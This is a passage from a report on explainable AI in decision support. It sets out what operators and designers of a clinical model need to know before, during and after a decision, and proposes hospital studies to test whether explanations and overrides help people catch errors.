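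### Before, during and after a decision

The evidence better supports dividing information by when people need it than strictly by their role. Operators and designers both need information about the whole model and about single cases, but at different times and for different decisions.

| When | For the operator | For the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | The tool's purpose, its known weak spots and how it trades missed cases against false alarms | Error rates and calibration by group, a description of the whole model, and explanations of edge cases |
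| At the moment of decision | Warnings about inputs and the operating domain, and any fact that could change the choice | An automatic record of what the tool received and displayed |
| Afterwards | The outcome, reasons to include in a report, and a reply to any override | Overrides with their reasons, outcomes by group, and explanations of incidents |

Researchers have tested explanations most thoroughly at the point when someone decides whether to follow a recommendation. In most of those experiments, explaining the model's reasoning didn't help people reject wrong recommendations. Warnings about a missing or implausible input might work better, but the studies described here didn't test them separately.

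The case for telling operators about the model before use is plausible but rests mainly on interviews and on the reported change in pathologists' strategies. A hospital could test it by giving half of its doctors the page that lists asthma as a weakness of the model. All the doctors would decide the same cases, including patients with asthma for whom the recommendation is wrong and others for whom it is right. If the page works, the doctors who read it should reject more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the correct ones.

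The final stage has the least evidence from controlled studies. Engineers use explanations to debug models, but the BMW surveys measured opinions, not whether feedback from assessors exposed faults. A hospital could measure this by recording how many of the faults it corrects were first found through an override, and how long each took to fix. It should also count the faults that showed up only in the outcomes, because its doctors missed those.
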